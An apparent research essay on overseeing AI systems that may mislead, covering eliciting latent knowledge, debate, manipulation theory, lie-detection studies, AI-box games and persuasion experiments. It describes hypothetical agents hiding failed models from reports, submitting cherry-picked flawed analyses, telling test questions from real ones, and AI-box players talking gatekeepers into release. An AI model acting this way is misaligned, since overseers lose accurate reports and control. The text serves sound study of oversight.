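In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) restate the problem as how to get a model to report information it already has. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that searches for actions leading to footage people like. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks good whatever is happening. To predict that footage correctly, the model probably has to represent the tampering internally. It would then have information about the tampering that people watching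 the footage lack.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) often uses the example of a diamond in a vault. An obvious way to check on the diamond is to train a second program, a reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The trainers reward the reporter for correct answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure of the truth.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the model knows into human terms, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls "direct translation". The other, the "human simulator", predicts what a person would conclude from the same observations and gives that answer. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and in those cases the trainers don't have the right answer to reward.

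ARC's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answers in both.

The agent in the retail example could learn the same habit if the raters who reward its answers see only finished reports. When the analyst asks how many statistical models it tried, it might give the number a reader of the report would expect. For example, it might answer "one" because the report describes one model, even though it fitted forty.

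ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. One strategy in the prize contest was to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening, and so differ between the two vault worlds. This would penalise a pure human simulator. But a reporter's answers can also vary for irrelevant reasons, and someone has to tell the two kinds of variation apart.

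ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes later work on distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will really stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay. Anomaly detection is meant to flag a prediction that the model produces in an unusual way internally, even if nobody can say what the unusual part means. An overseer would then not need a full model of the domain, but she would still need a collection of cases she trusts.

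This is a more hopeful way to look at the problem than informed oversight, because the domain knowledge the overseer lacks is already inside the system. If she could extract it, she wouldn't need to learn the domain herself.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Extracting a system's knowledge doesn't help if the system can't locate its own mistake. Researchers ran into this problem, called the obfuscated arguments problem, while working on debate, a proposed form of oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. One system can present a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through steps that all look plausible. The other may have high confidence that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step, and the system that made the argument may be unable to find it too.

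Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check one step thoroughly. An opponent who knows which step is wrong can point to it and win, but one who has to guess will pick it only 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge checks a correct step and finds no error, as she would if the whole argument were sound.

An overseer who distrusted long arguments would have good grounds, but she would also reject sound ones. If each step of a 100-step argument has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all the steps are right only 37% of the time. But an ordinary data analysis may easily involve a hundred small decisions about what to drop, merge or correct.

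An agent can exploit this without recognising its own errors. It can produce long analyses until one recommends the scheme, then submit that one. An analysis is more likely to be selected this way if it contains a mistake in the scheme's favour. If the analyst asks whether the agent knows of a mistake in the report, the agent can truthfully say no.

Domain knowledge, unlike careful checking, lets an overseer reject a conclusion without finding the error behind it. An analyst with years in retail may know that a 5% discount has never raised sales by 40% anywhere, so she can reject an analysis that claims it did. She will sometimes reject a correct result this way, because surprising results are occasionally true.

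### When manipulation resembles education

In the cases so far, the overseer has at least known which questions she wanted to get right. Wei Dai, who often writes about AI alignment, and Christiano argued about what happens when the AI is also teaching her what to think or want. They had this exchange in the comments on a LessWrong post, *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018). Corrigibility here means roughly that an AI is helpful to its user and keeps the user in control.

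Armstrong imagines a valet helping an ageing billionaire who wants to look through family photographs before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't get through all the albums, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which pictures go on top. That is plainly manipulation, and a representative selection would be better. But suppose the billionaire wants to give to charity instead, has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could stress administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or focus on health or animals, and each of these fits the billionaire's vague values. Armstrong concludes that a list of forbidden techniques isn't enough, because an AI might lead someone to the same conclusion through an hour of pleasant conversation. We would have to judge the outcome against some idealised version of what the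 person should have ended up believing or valuing.

Christiano replied that the pleasantness of the conversation doesn't matter. If asked whether he wanted his AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, he would say no, so he would ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it admitted that it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it to stop. If it lied, he could ask related questions and would probably notice an inconsistency. An AI could only pass a series of such tests by telling an elaborate set of consistent lies, and Christiano thought the difference between that and honest behaviour was clear enough to base a definition on.

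Dai's counterexample was an AI that has nothing to hide. It tells the user that he should probably hold some value X, and offers to go through the most important arguments for and against. It is sincere, but its understanding of moral philosophy is skewed, so it gives some kinds of argument too much weight. It also works hard to make the arguments easy to understand, which happens to make them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as he likes and get honest answers, and he may still end up convinced of something false. Dai added that the same could happen with beliefs about facts or choices of strategy.

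Christiano accepted that this could happen, and said that people also reach wrong moral conclusions when they deliberate alone. He wanted an AI that tries to help people in the way they want to be helped, which can include being cautious about irreversible commitments. Dai worried that small errors in the AI's understanding of how people want their values to develop could grow into large ones. Dai also worried that many users have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop, so the AI's own tendencies would decide it for them. Christiano agreed that these were real open problems but gave them lower priority than making AI corrigible.

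Christiano and Dai were partly discussing different failures. Christiano's questions are meant to expose an AI with a hidden aim. The AI in Dai's example has no hidden aim, so by the definition used here its skewed answer is closer to honest error than to manipulation, unless its training favoured the skew because it persuades. The user is misled either way. Someone who already knows the philosophy well enough to ask why the AI passed so quickly over a standard objection is best placed to notice.

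Armstrong's simpler objection to asking an AI about its aims was that true answers can mislead. The valet who is slanting the will could say that he is doing his best to help the billionaire write it, as his job requires. Rohin Shah, another commenter, suggested that an AI should ideally list the ways it could persuade someone and ask which ones they would endorse. That would help a user who understands the options, but an AI that leaves one off the list has the same advantage as an agent that leaves thirty-nine models out of its report.

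### Whether the concept of manipulation is sound

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI built on brain-like principles, doubts that there is a precise concept of manipulation to detect. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he traces the everyday idea to intuitions about free will. People tend to think a person's deepest wants have no outside cause. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the action to Bob's will and say he manipulated her. If she presses it for her own reasons, we trace it to her will and don't ask what caused those reasons.

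Byrnes objects that wants always have earlier causes, such as hunger, upbringing or the last conversation someone had. The better an AI can predict what will make a person want something, the less sense it makes to ask whether the want was really the person's own. He adds that people often choose between calling influence "counsel" and "manipulation" based on whether they approve of it. *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, for example, could have had a much less flattering title.

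Byrnes also finds a problem with each of several attempts at a better definition. One compares what a person wants after talking to the AI with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing, but simply learning true facts can change what people want. Another requires the AI to be indifferent to what she ends up wanting. Byrnes likes much about this idea but thinks it would make the AI useless as a teacher, because explaining a difficult idea well requires caring whether the listener understands it, and beliefs and wants are entangled. A third compares her conclusions with those she would reach after ideal reflection. He thinks this is worth considering but has no idea how to train the kind of AI he has in mind to aim at it.

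A commenter replied that some workable concept of manipulation must exist. The commenter argued that an intelligent system breaks problems into parts, and if the process working on one part could overwrite the goals of the others, the system would never get anything complicated done. So any capable mind must contain some rule against manipulation among its own parts. Byrnes answered that human minds don't consist of separate modules in that sense. Someone drying a sweater before going out remembers the whole time that she wants to look nice, so she doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer. Another reply was that people often do lose sight of the larger aim.

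Byrnes's argument seems strongest for long relationships in which an AI gradually changes what a person cares about. It matters less for the retail analyst, because whether discounts raised sales doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and her employer's wish not to waste money probably won't change within a week. But the argument weakens any definition of manipulation based on what she would object to, including the one used here, because an adviser could change that too. Byrnes says people should judge the influence before it happens, since a brainwashed person will be glad of the brainwashing. An organisation can do this by writing down in advance what it would object to, such as leaving failed analyses out of a report.

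### Checks that need little domain knowledge

Some checks could in principle work for an overseer who can't recognise a wrong answer, but each relies on an assumption about the adviser or the test instead of domain knowledge.

The easiest check is to look for contradictions. The overseer asks the same thing in several ways, or questions two copies of the system separately, and compares the answers. Christiano proposed this check, which assumes that a false story is harder to keep consistent than a true one. That may be true of a person under questioning, but it is less clear for an AI that works out each time what the overseer would expect to hear, because those answers will agree with each other, and two copies can arrive at the same story without communicating. The check also misses statements that are true but selective. Honest systems also contradict themselves by accident. If 20% of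 honest systems and 60% of dishonest ones would contradict themselves in a given interview, one contradiction favours dishonesty by only 3 to 1.

The overseer can also mix in test questions whose answers somebody already knows. If an adviser slants 10% of its answers, there is an 88% chance that it will give at least one slanted answer to 20 test questions. If it slants 1%, the chance is 18%. These figures assume that the adviser can't tell the test questions from the real ones and treats both alike. An adviser that can tell them apart will pass every time. The known answers usually come from an expert or from old cases that have since resolved, so the overseer is relying on an outside domain model. She learns little about questions that even the expert would get wrong. ARC's human simulator would pass any test whose answers people had worked out correctly from the same observations.

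A third option is to have an opposing adviser attack the first one's case. This assumes that the opponent can find what the first adviser left out and has a reason to reveal it. It also assumes that the overseer can tell a good objection from a bad one, which usually takes less knowledge than finding the objection herself. Even an equally able opponent may not find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. A fluent opponent can also talk the overseer out of a correct answer, which may leave her worse off than with one honest adviser. Later sections describe experiments on whether debate helps in practice.

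The last check works without anyone knowing the right answers. An organisation can flip a coin in each case to decide whether an adviser is assigned to lean towards A or B, and then compare the overseers' decisions. Suppose they choose A in 70 of 100 cases when the adviser leans towards A, and in 40 of 100 when it leans towards B. Since the coin has nothing to do with the merits, the 30-point difference estimates the adviser's influence. With samples of this size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7 points, so an influence of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from none.

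This test measures how easily an adviser can sway the overseers, not whether the adviser they actually use is trying to. Applying the result to a real system means assuming that a lean from its training would work on people in much the same way as one that experimenters assigned. A variation tests the adviser itself. The organisation again flips a coin to decide whether to tell the adviser that its developer would profit from A or from B, then checks whether its recommendations tend to favour the option named. An honest adviser's recommendations shouldn't depend on what it was told about the profits. The variation assumes that the adviser believes this information, and it can't detect a lean unrelated to those profits.

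## Evidence from people who mislead other people

Some sellers also decide what their customers need. A dentist who finds a cavity usually earns the fee for filling it, and a mechanic who says the brakes are worn will fit the new ones. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer often can't judge even afterwards whether she needed what she bought. The seller can mislead her without being cleverer than she is, because he knows more about the tooth or the car. Field experiments in these markets therefore measure how much sellers can gain from an information gap if they are willing to exploit it.

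### Taxi drivers, dentists and repair shops

A taxi ride is a credence good if the passenger doesn't know the city. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013), five undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes in Athens. They travelled in groups of three, each in a separate taxi. One passenger in each group named the destination in Greek, as a local would. Another added, also in Greek, that he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare rules either.

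Drivers hardly ever took locals on detours, but both kinds of stranger got detours about twice as long on average. About one in five foreigners paid more than the correct fare for the distance, compared with about 5% of Greek speakers. Most drivers were honest. Those who cheated seem to have chosen passengers who were unlikely to notice, and Carroll and colleagues would treat roughly this kind of adjustment to the victim as a sign of intent.

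The passengers couldn't have measured this from the back seat. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), an early version of the study, explains that each passenger carried a hidden GPS logger and left a minute or two after the one before. The researchers could then compare routes driven in the same traffic and calculate the correct fare from the official tariff. They chose taxis partly because an unnecessary car repair might be an honest mistake or excessive caution. Drivers who took detours because they were lost would have done so with local passengers too.

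A taxi driver can overcharge a passenger without doing anything that would look wrong on a phone map. Bindra and Pearce (2022), in *The effect of priming on fraud*, sent 40 testers on 600 taxi rides in Vienna, all posing as foreigners who didn't know the way. On average, the drivers took the best route or one very close to it, but the fares were about 44% higher than they should have been because drivers added charges by pressing a button on the meter.

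On some rides, the tester mentioned having read that about 80% of taxi drivers were honest. Fares on those rides were 5.5% higher than on rides without the remark. Bindra and Pearce suggest that the remark may have changed how likely drivers thought they were to be caught. Telling drivers that 20% were dishonest, which is the same information, had no clear effect.

Medical advice is harder to study because someone has to establish what the patient needs. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one man with the same X-ray to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had slight decay that hadn't gone beyond the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a tooth, and four reference dentists had examined him and independently agreed that he needed no treatment. Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling,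 and their cost estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs. A second X-ray after the study showed that the decay hadn't advanced.

Some of the 50 may have been honestly mistaken, but the reference dentists thought the case left hardly any room for error. Dentists with open appointments were also more likely to recommend fillings, and each extra day of waiting time lowered the chance by more than a percentage point, which suggests that money played a part. The recommendations ranged from one filling to six and covered at least 13 different teeth, which could come from carelessness as easily as greed. The patient would have been billed the same in either case and could not have told which it was.

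That disagreement could help a patient who knows nothing about teeth. If he asked three dentists and followed the majority, his chance of an unnecessary filling would fall from 28% to about 19%. If he agreed to a filling only when all three recommended one, it would fall to about 2%, though he would miss some fillings he needed. These figures assume that the dentists err independently, which is plausible for strangers in separate practices. He could also ask each dentist which tooth was bad and compare their answers.

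Balafoutas advises customers to seem better informed than they are, for example by mentioning a fictitious doctor in the family or asking the mechanic to put the old parts in the boot. The evidence that this works is mixed. On half of the Zurich visits, the patient said he had sent his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for the answer. This made no significant difference to how often dentists recommended fillings. But Gottschalk and colleagues describe experiments in Chinese hospitals in which antibiotic prescriptions fell from 64% of visits to 39% when test patients with flu-like complaints signalled that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics.

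The Chinese patients knew a general rule that was enough to decide their case, but the Zurich patient could not use one to work out how deep the decay in his own tooth went, and he had not yet received an answer from the website. An overseer may likewise get more protection from asking about a specific known abuse, such as unreported models, than from mentioning that someone else will look at the work.

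Sellers also cheat more when somebody other than the customer is paying, and most overseers don't pay for the AI's work themselves. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes an experiment in which economists sent secret shoppers to 61 Austrian repair shops with machines that had the same faulty memory module. Half the shoppers said they were insured, and the shops were more likely to overcharge them for labour. Bindra and Pearce cite a similar result from Athens, where drivers overcharged more when passengers said their employer would pay.

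Language models can behave like these sellers. In one set of simulations in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), models playing experts had to solve the customer's problem but could bill for a more expensive treatment than necessary. They always overcharged unless the researchers gave them a dislike of unequal outcomes.

### Telling lies from truths

A customer who can't check a seller's work would probably struggle to catch him lying by the way he talks. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports covering 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute. On average, people were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47%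 of the lies.

Judgements this poor are very weak evidence. People called 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies, so they were only 1.2 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was one. If one statement in ten is a lie, a statement they call a lie has about a 12% chance of being one.

Bond and DePaulo found that experts, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, were no better than non-experts at detecting lies in 20 comparisons where both groups judged the same statements. Across the whole literature, experts were somewhat more suspicious, but people who are more suspicious catch more lies only by doubting more honest people as well. In *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006), Aamodt and Custer reached the same conclusion about professionals from 108 studies, and found that confidence, education and experience had no significant relation to accuracy.

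Looking for an unusually gifted lie-spotter would not help much either. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo compared individuals. The best scored about 75%, no higher than the top score expected if that many people were all guessing.

Most AI systems communicate with their overseers in text, but this may not make their lies harder to detect. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people who read transcripts did about as well as people who could see and hear the speaker, and people who had only the picture were close to chance. An AI's fluency may be a greater obstacle. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent, with a correlation of 0.59. A language model that writes fluent, well-organised reports won't often seem incompetent, whether or not the reports are true.

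Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains why people tend to believe each other with what he calls truth-default theory. In his theory, people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and listeners believe them unless something triggers doubt. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine mentions his book on the subject, then points out that most readers won't have wondered until then whether he really wrote it. Believing by default is usually right and saves a lot of effort, but it leaves people open to the occasional liar.

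A rival theory holds that people have no such default and instead guess as best they can from what they know about how honest others usually are. Levine and Street write in *Lie–truth judgments* that the two theories make many of the same predictions. Under either theory, people will give the benefit of the doubt to an AI that has been right for months. Experiments may understate how trusting people are, since participants have been told to look for lies.

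Levine's answer to the 54% figure is that people seldom catch lies by watching the liar and instead find out later from other evidence. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) summarises four studies in which people recalled how they had discovered a lie. About 82% of the clues they reported were things like physical evidence, information from a third person or a confession, and 17% were the liar's behaviour. A further study by Sánchez and Masip (2020) did not find this difference. These figures cover only lies that were discovered, so they don't measure how many went undetected.

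Experiments that supply outside information support Levine more directly. Sánchez and colleagues cite eight experiments in which people who saw only behaviour were right 57% of the time, and people who also had relevant background knowledge were right 75%. In another experiment, people who watched the speakers scored 51%. Those who were also told what each speaker stood to gain scored 76%, and those who knew the incentives but couldn't see the speakers scored 97%. The incentives in that experiment must have predicted lying almost perfectly, which real incentives rarely do. Still, seeing the speakers made people much worse at using what they knew.

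Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, therefore advises interviewers to ignore demeanour and to investigate before asking questions. The retail analyst would open the agent's code before asking it how many models it had fitted. Levine adds that how plausible a claim seems depends on what the listener knows (the domain model). Someone who knows the lie-detection literature would find 36% accuracy in a study suspicious because the usual figure is 54%, while other readers would see only that it is poor.

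Waiting for outside evidence helps less in markets for credence goods, because the evidence may never arrive. If the Zurich patient had agreed to a filling, the dentist would have drilled away the evidence that the tooth didn't need one. The retail chain would have sales figures a year later, but if every branch had adopted the discount, there would be no branches without it to compare them with.

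### Intelligence and manipulativeness

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* combined 48 independent samples and found no consistent relation between general mental ability and any of the three "dark triad" traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (roughly, a readiness to use and deceive other people). The results didn't support the "evil genius" hypothesis, that cleverness makes people manipulative, or its opposite, that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for their disadvantage.

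A later meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, identified 143 studies and also found no meaningful relation. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs its own psychological surveys, puts the correlations in the two analyses between −0.06 and 0.08. Even a correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people.

Manipulative people don't seem to do especially well at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 245 samples with almost 44,000 people and found that those higher in Machiavellianism or psychopathy tended to perform worse at their jobs.

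These findings are decent reason to doubt that greater intelligence alone would make a system more inclined to manipulate. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would succeed if it tried. Personality tests measure willingness to manipulate, and a clever person who seldom does it may still be very good at it. Job performance is also a poor measure of skill at manipulation, since most jobs mainly require other skills.

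### The AI-box role-plays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, began the AI-box role-plays in 2002, in which one player acts as a confined AI and the other as its gatekeeper. He was responding to people who said they couldn't imagine even a vastly superhuman AI persuading them to let it out once they had decided not to. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the usual rules. The players exchange typed messages for two hours, and the gatekeeper wins by not agreeing to release the AI in that time. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase doesn't count.

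Yudkowsky played the AI in at least five games. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, a web page about the game, he won the first two. People then began offering him up to $5,000 if he could persuade them, and he won one of three more games and lost two. He stopped in 2005 because he didn't like what losing turned him into. Others have tried since. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins for the AI player, while *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* reports a loss to a keeper who found the game uninteresting.

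If the reports are honest, a few keepers gave in to an ordinary human even though they knew exactly what the other player wanted and only had to keep refusing. This makes it hard to claim that nobody could be talked into such a thing, but the games provide almost no evidence of how often it would happen. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, and even that range assumes a random sample of players. The later keepers came to Yudkowsky because they were sure they would win, and other AI players tried because they thought they could win. Players also decide which games to report.

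Yudkowsky never published his transcripts, and the transcripts that other players have released seem to come mostly from games the keeper won. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the players who won as the AI manipulated their keepers or persuaded them fairly. A keeper might, for instance, have been persuaded to lose because a reported escape would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, an argument that wouldn't justify releasing a real AI.

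The keeper's task also differs from an overseer's. A keeper can win by repeating the same refusal for two hours, as one commenter on the losing game proposed to do, but an overseer can't do her job that way. On the other hand, Yudkowsky's rules forbid the keeper to consult friends, and the two-hour limit leaves no time to sleep on the decision. The same commenter would want to do both before answering a real AI.

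## Experiments on whether more capable models manipulate better

If greater ability makes a manipulator more successful, stronger models should influence people more than weaker ones do at the same task. Researchers have tested this mostly with political persuasion, because it is easy to measure. A model argues for a policy, participants rate how much they agree with it, and the researchers compare their ratings with those of people who heard no such argument. The difference, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100, is the model's persuasive effect.

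These experiments are only indirect evidence about manipulation, because policy opinions have no ground truth and a model can change them with good reasons. The researchers also tell the models to persuade, so the experiments measure what models can do when asked. Separate benchmarks test whether models tend to persuade without being told to.

### Model size and training

In 2024, the largest language models seemed to gain very little persuasiveness from their size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues, and ran a survey experiment with 25,982 people. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of a model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside it), so each tenfold increase in size, whether from 1 to 10 billion parameters or from 10 to 100 billion,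 added about 2.9 points on their estimate.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that two of the best models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with only 7 billion parameters. No model wrote significantly more persuasive messages than the researchers did. The researchers found that size helped because larger models more reliably wrote coherent text, stayed on topic and argued for the side they were given. When they adjusted for this, size no longer had a significant effect. The best models already had perfect scores for completing the task, so the researchers expected that written messages would soon stop getting more persuasive.

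Experiments in 2024 tested single messages from models that nobody had trained to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with models about 707 political issues. Conversation was more persuasive than a written message, by 41% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 52% with the larger GPT-4.5.

Persuasiveness still rose with model size, but slowly. Across 17 base models (models before developers adapt them for conversation), each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points. At that rate, a model trained with a hundred times the compute of the largest ones in the study would gain about 3.2 points. By comparison, a conversation with a model simply told to be as persuasive as possible already moved people by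 about 8 points.

How developers trained a model after this first stage could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be equally large differed by 3.5 points. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both thought to be considerably larger. Among models whose developers had each finished the training in their own way, the researchers found no reliable relation between size and persuasiveness.

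The researchers also optimized models for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model chose the one it predicted would work best. This made openly available models 2.32 points more persuasive, as much as a 29-fold increase in compute would add at the average rate. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

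Models also persuaded more when told to supply facts and evidence, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

The training and the instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which is the closest the study comes to showing manipulation. The second model picked replies for their expected effect on beliefs, and nobody asked it for falsehoods. If it picked false claims because they were persuasive, that would count as manipulation as defined here. But the falsehoods may instead be a by-product of models making more claims and so getting more of them wrong.

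An overseer can't conclude that a system is bad at persuasion just because it is less capable than she is, or less capable than last year's model. Someone may have trained it to persuade, or trained it on approval ratings that had a similar effect.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 19,145 people. In one part of the study, a campaign-style video raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. Conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 points. An earlier study with an older model had found no clear difference between AI and adverts, so Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability have made models more persuasive.

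Their ranking of models doesn't fit that conclusion well. Grok 4 was the least persuasive in both of their experiments, although it had scored about twice as high on a broad expert-level exam as OpenAI's o3, which was released three months earlier. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. General ability may well have made all the models more persuasive, while other differences between them determined their ranking.

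Chen and colleagues also found that telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Changes of mind were strongly associated with urging people to act, for example by calling a representative, but not significantly with citing sources and numbers. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so a model may have urged action mainly on people who were already changing their minds.

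### AI against expert human persuaders

Whether AI was more persuasive than people remained unclear through 2025. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. Liu, Salvi and colleagues found in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) that AI was more persuasive than people who had an incentive to succeed, but these people weren't professional persuaders.

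Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger opponents for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the study of 18,978 conversations mentioned earlier. The human persuaders included laypeople, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance. They also practised live and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

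In the first three of the four experiments, participants discussed a British policy by text for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first two experiments, the AI shifted participants' opinions by an average of 13.9 points relative to a control group who chatted to an AI about something neutral. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller, and no individual human persuader was more persuasive than the AI.

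The second experiment gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead. The researchers also tested a version of the AI restricted to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
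|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The AI did 4.2 points worse under the restrictions, which left it level with the coached debaters. If it had been better than them at choosing arguments or reading people, it should have kept some lead even with only 55 words and a minute and a half to produce them. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a conversation.

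Other results in the study support this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI nearly 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it. The gap was about half as large for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasive effect between AI and humans.

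This explanation has some weaknesses. The restrictions changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The number of claims was not assigned at random, and Chen and colleagues' result for GPT-5 suggests that pushing a model towards facts can backfire. The debaters also needed coaching to match the restricted AI. Without it, they were 6.0 points behind the unrestricted AI, which would put them nearly two points behind the restricted one, although they took part in a separate experiment.

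The result still matters for an AI that is no cleverer than its overseer, because such an AI can also write 300 words in a second. The experiment suggests that an overseer could weaken the AI's influence by limiting how much it may write, since the limits removed about 30% of the effect. But a short report also has less room for the facts she needs. An agent with only 55 words to describe its analysis could plausibly blame the limit for leaving out the other thirty-nine models.

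Participants weren't good at filtering out false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This fits the earlier evidence that people are poor at spotting lies from the way someone talks. The participants were ordinary members of an online survey panel, so the result doesn't show how an expert in the subject would do.

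The canvassers in the third experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and the AI beat them by 5.9 points. For the fourth experiment, the researchers chose Save the Children, a charity the canvassers should have been good at raising money for, since their firm had raised more than £800,000 for it. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that people give to charity anyway is weaker here, because the control group shows how much they would have given without persuasion.

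The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Fading matters a lot for elections, but it would do little to protect the retail analyst, whose approval takes effect on the day she gives it.

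The experiments have other limits as a guide to oversight. The participants had agreed to a conversation, had no duty to check anything and were talking to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople and negotiators, or persuaders whom people already know and trust, might do better than their experts did. Their study compared AI with people and did not set out to measure how persuasion grows with ability. Its result could have come from a model that produces more text than a person could but has roughly human skill at persuasion.

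### When the overseer's ability varies too

Persuasion experiments measure the persuader's skill without varying the audience's. To vary both, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used language models in place of people. In their games, a guard model tries to catch or stop a deceiver model, which they call Houdini. Each guard played each deceiver many times, and the researchers used the results to give every model two Elo ratings, one for each role.

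If the guard's rating is *G* and the deceiver's is *D*, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *G*)/400)).

If the deceiver's Elo rating in the game is 400 points higher than the guard's, the guard wins 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, of the time. If the gap is only 200 points, the guard wins 1/(1 + 3.16), or 24%, of the time.

These are ratings for skill at a particular game, and a model's general ability needn't translate into it one for one. Engels and colleagues assume that the relation has three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play properly, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line. It stops rising once the model plays as well as the game allows. If *g* is general ability, the middle stage runs from *g*₁ to *g*₂, and skill there is

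*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁),

where *E*₁ is skill at the bottom and *α* is the slope. With a slope of 0.5, a lead of 400 points in general ability is worth only 200 points in the game, so the guard wins 24% of the time instead of 9%.

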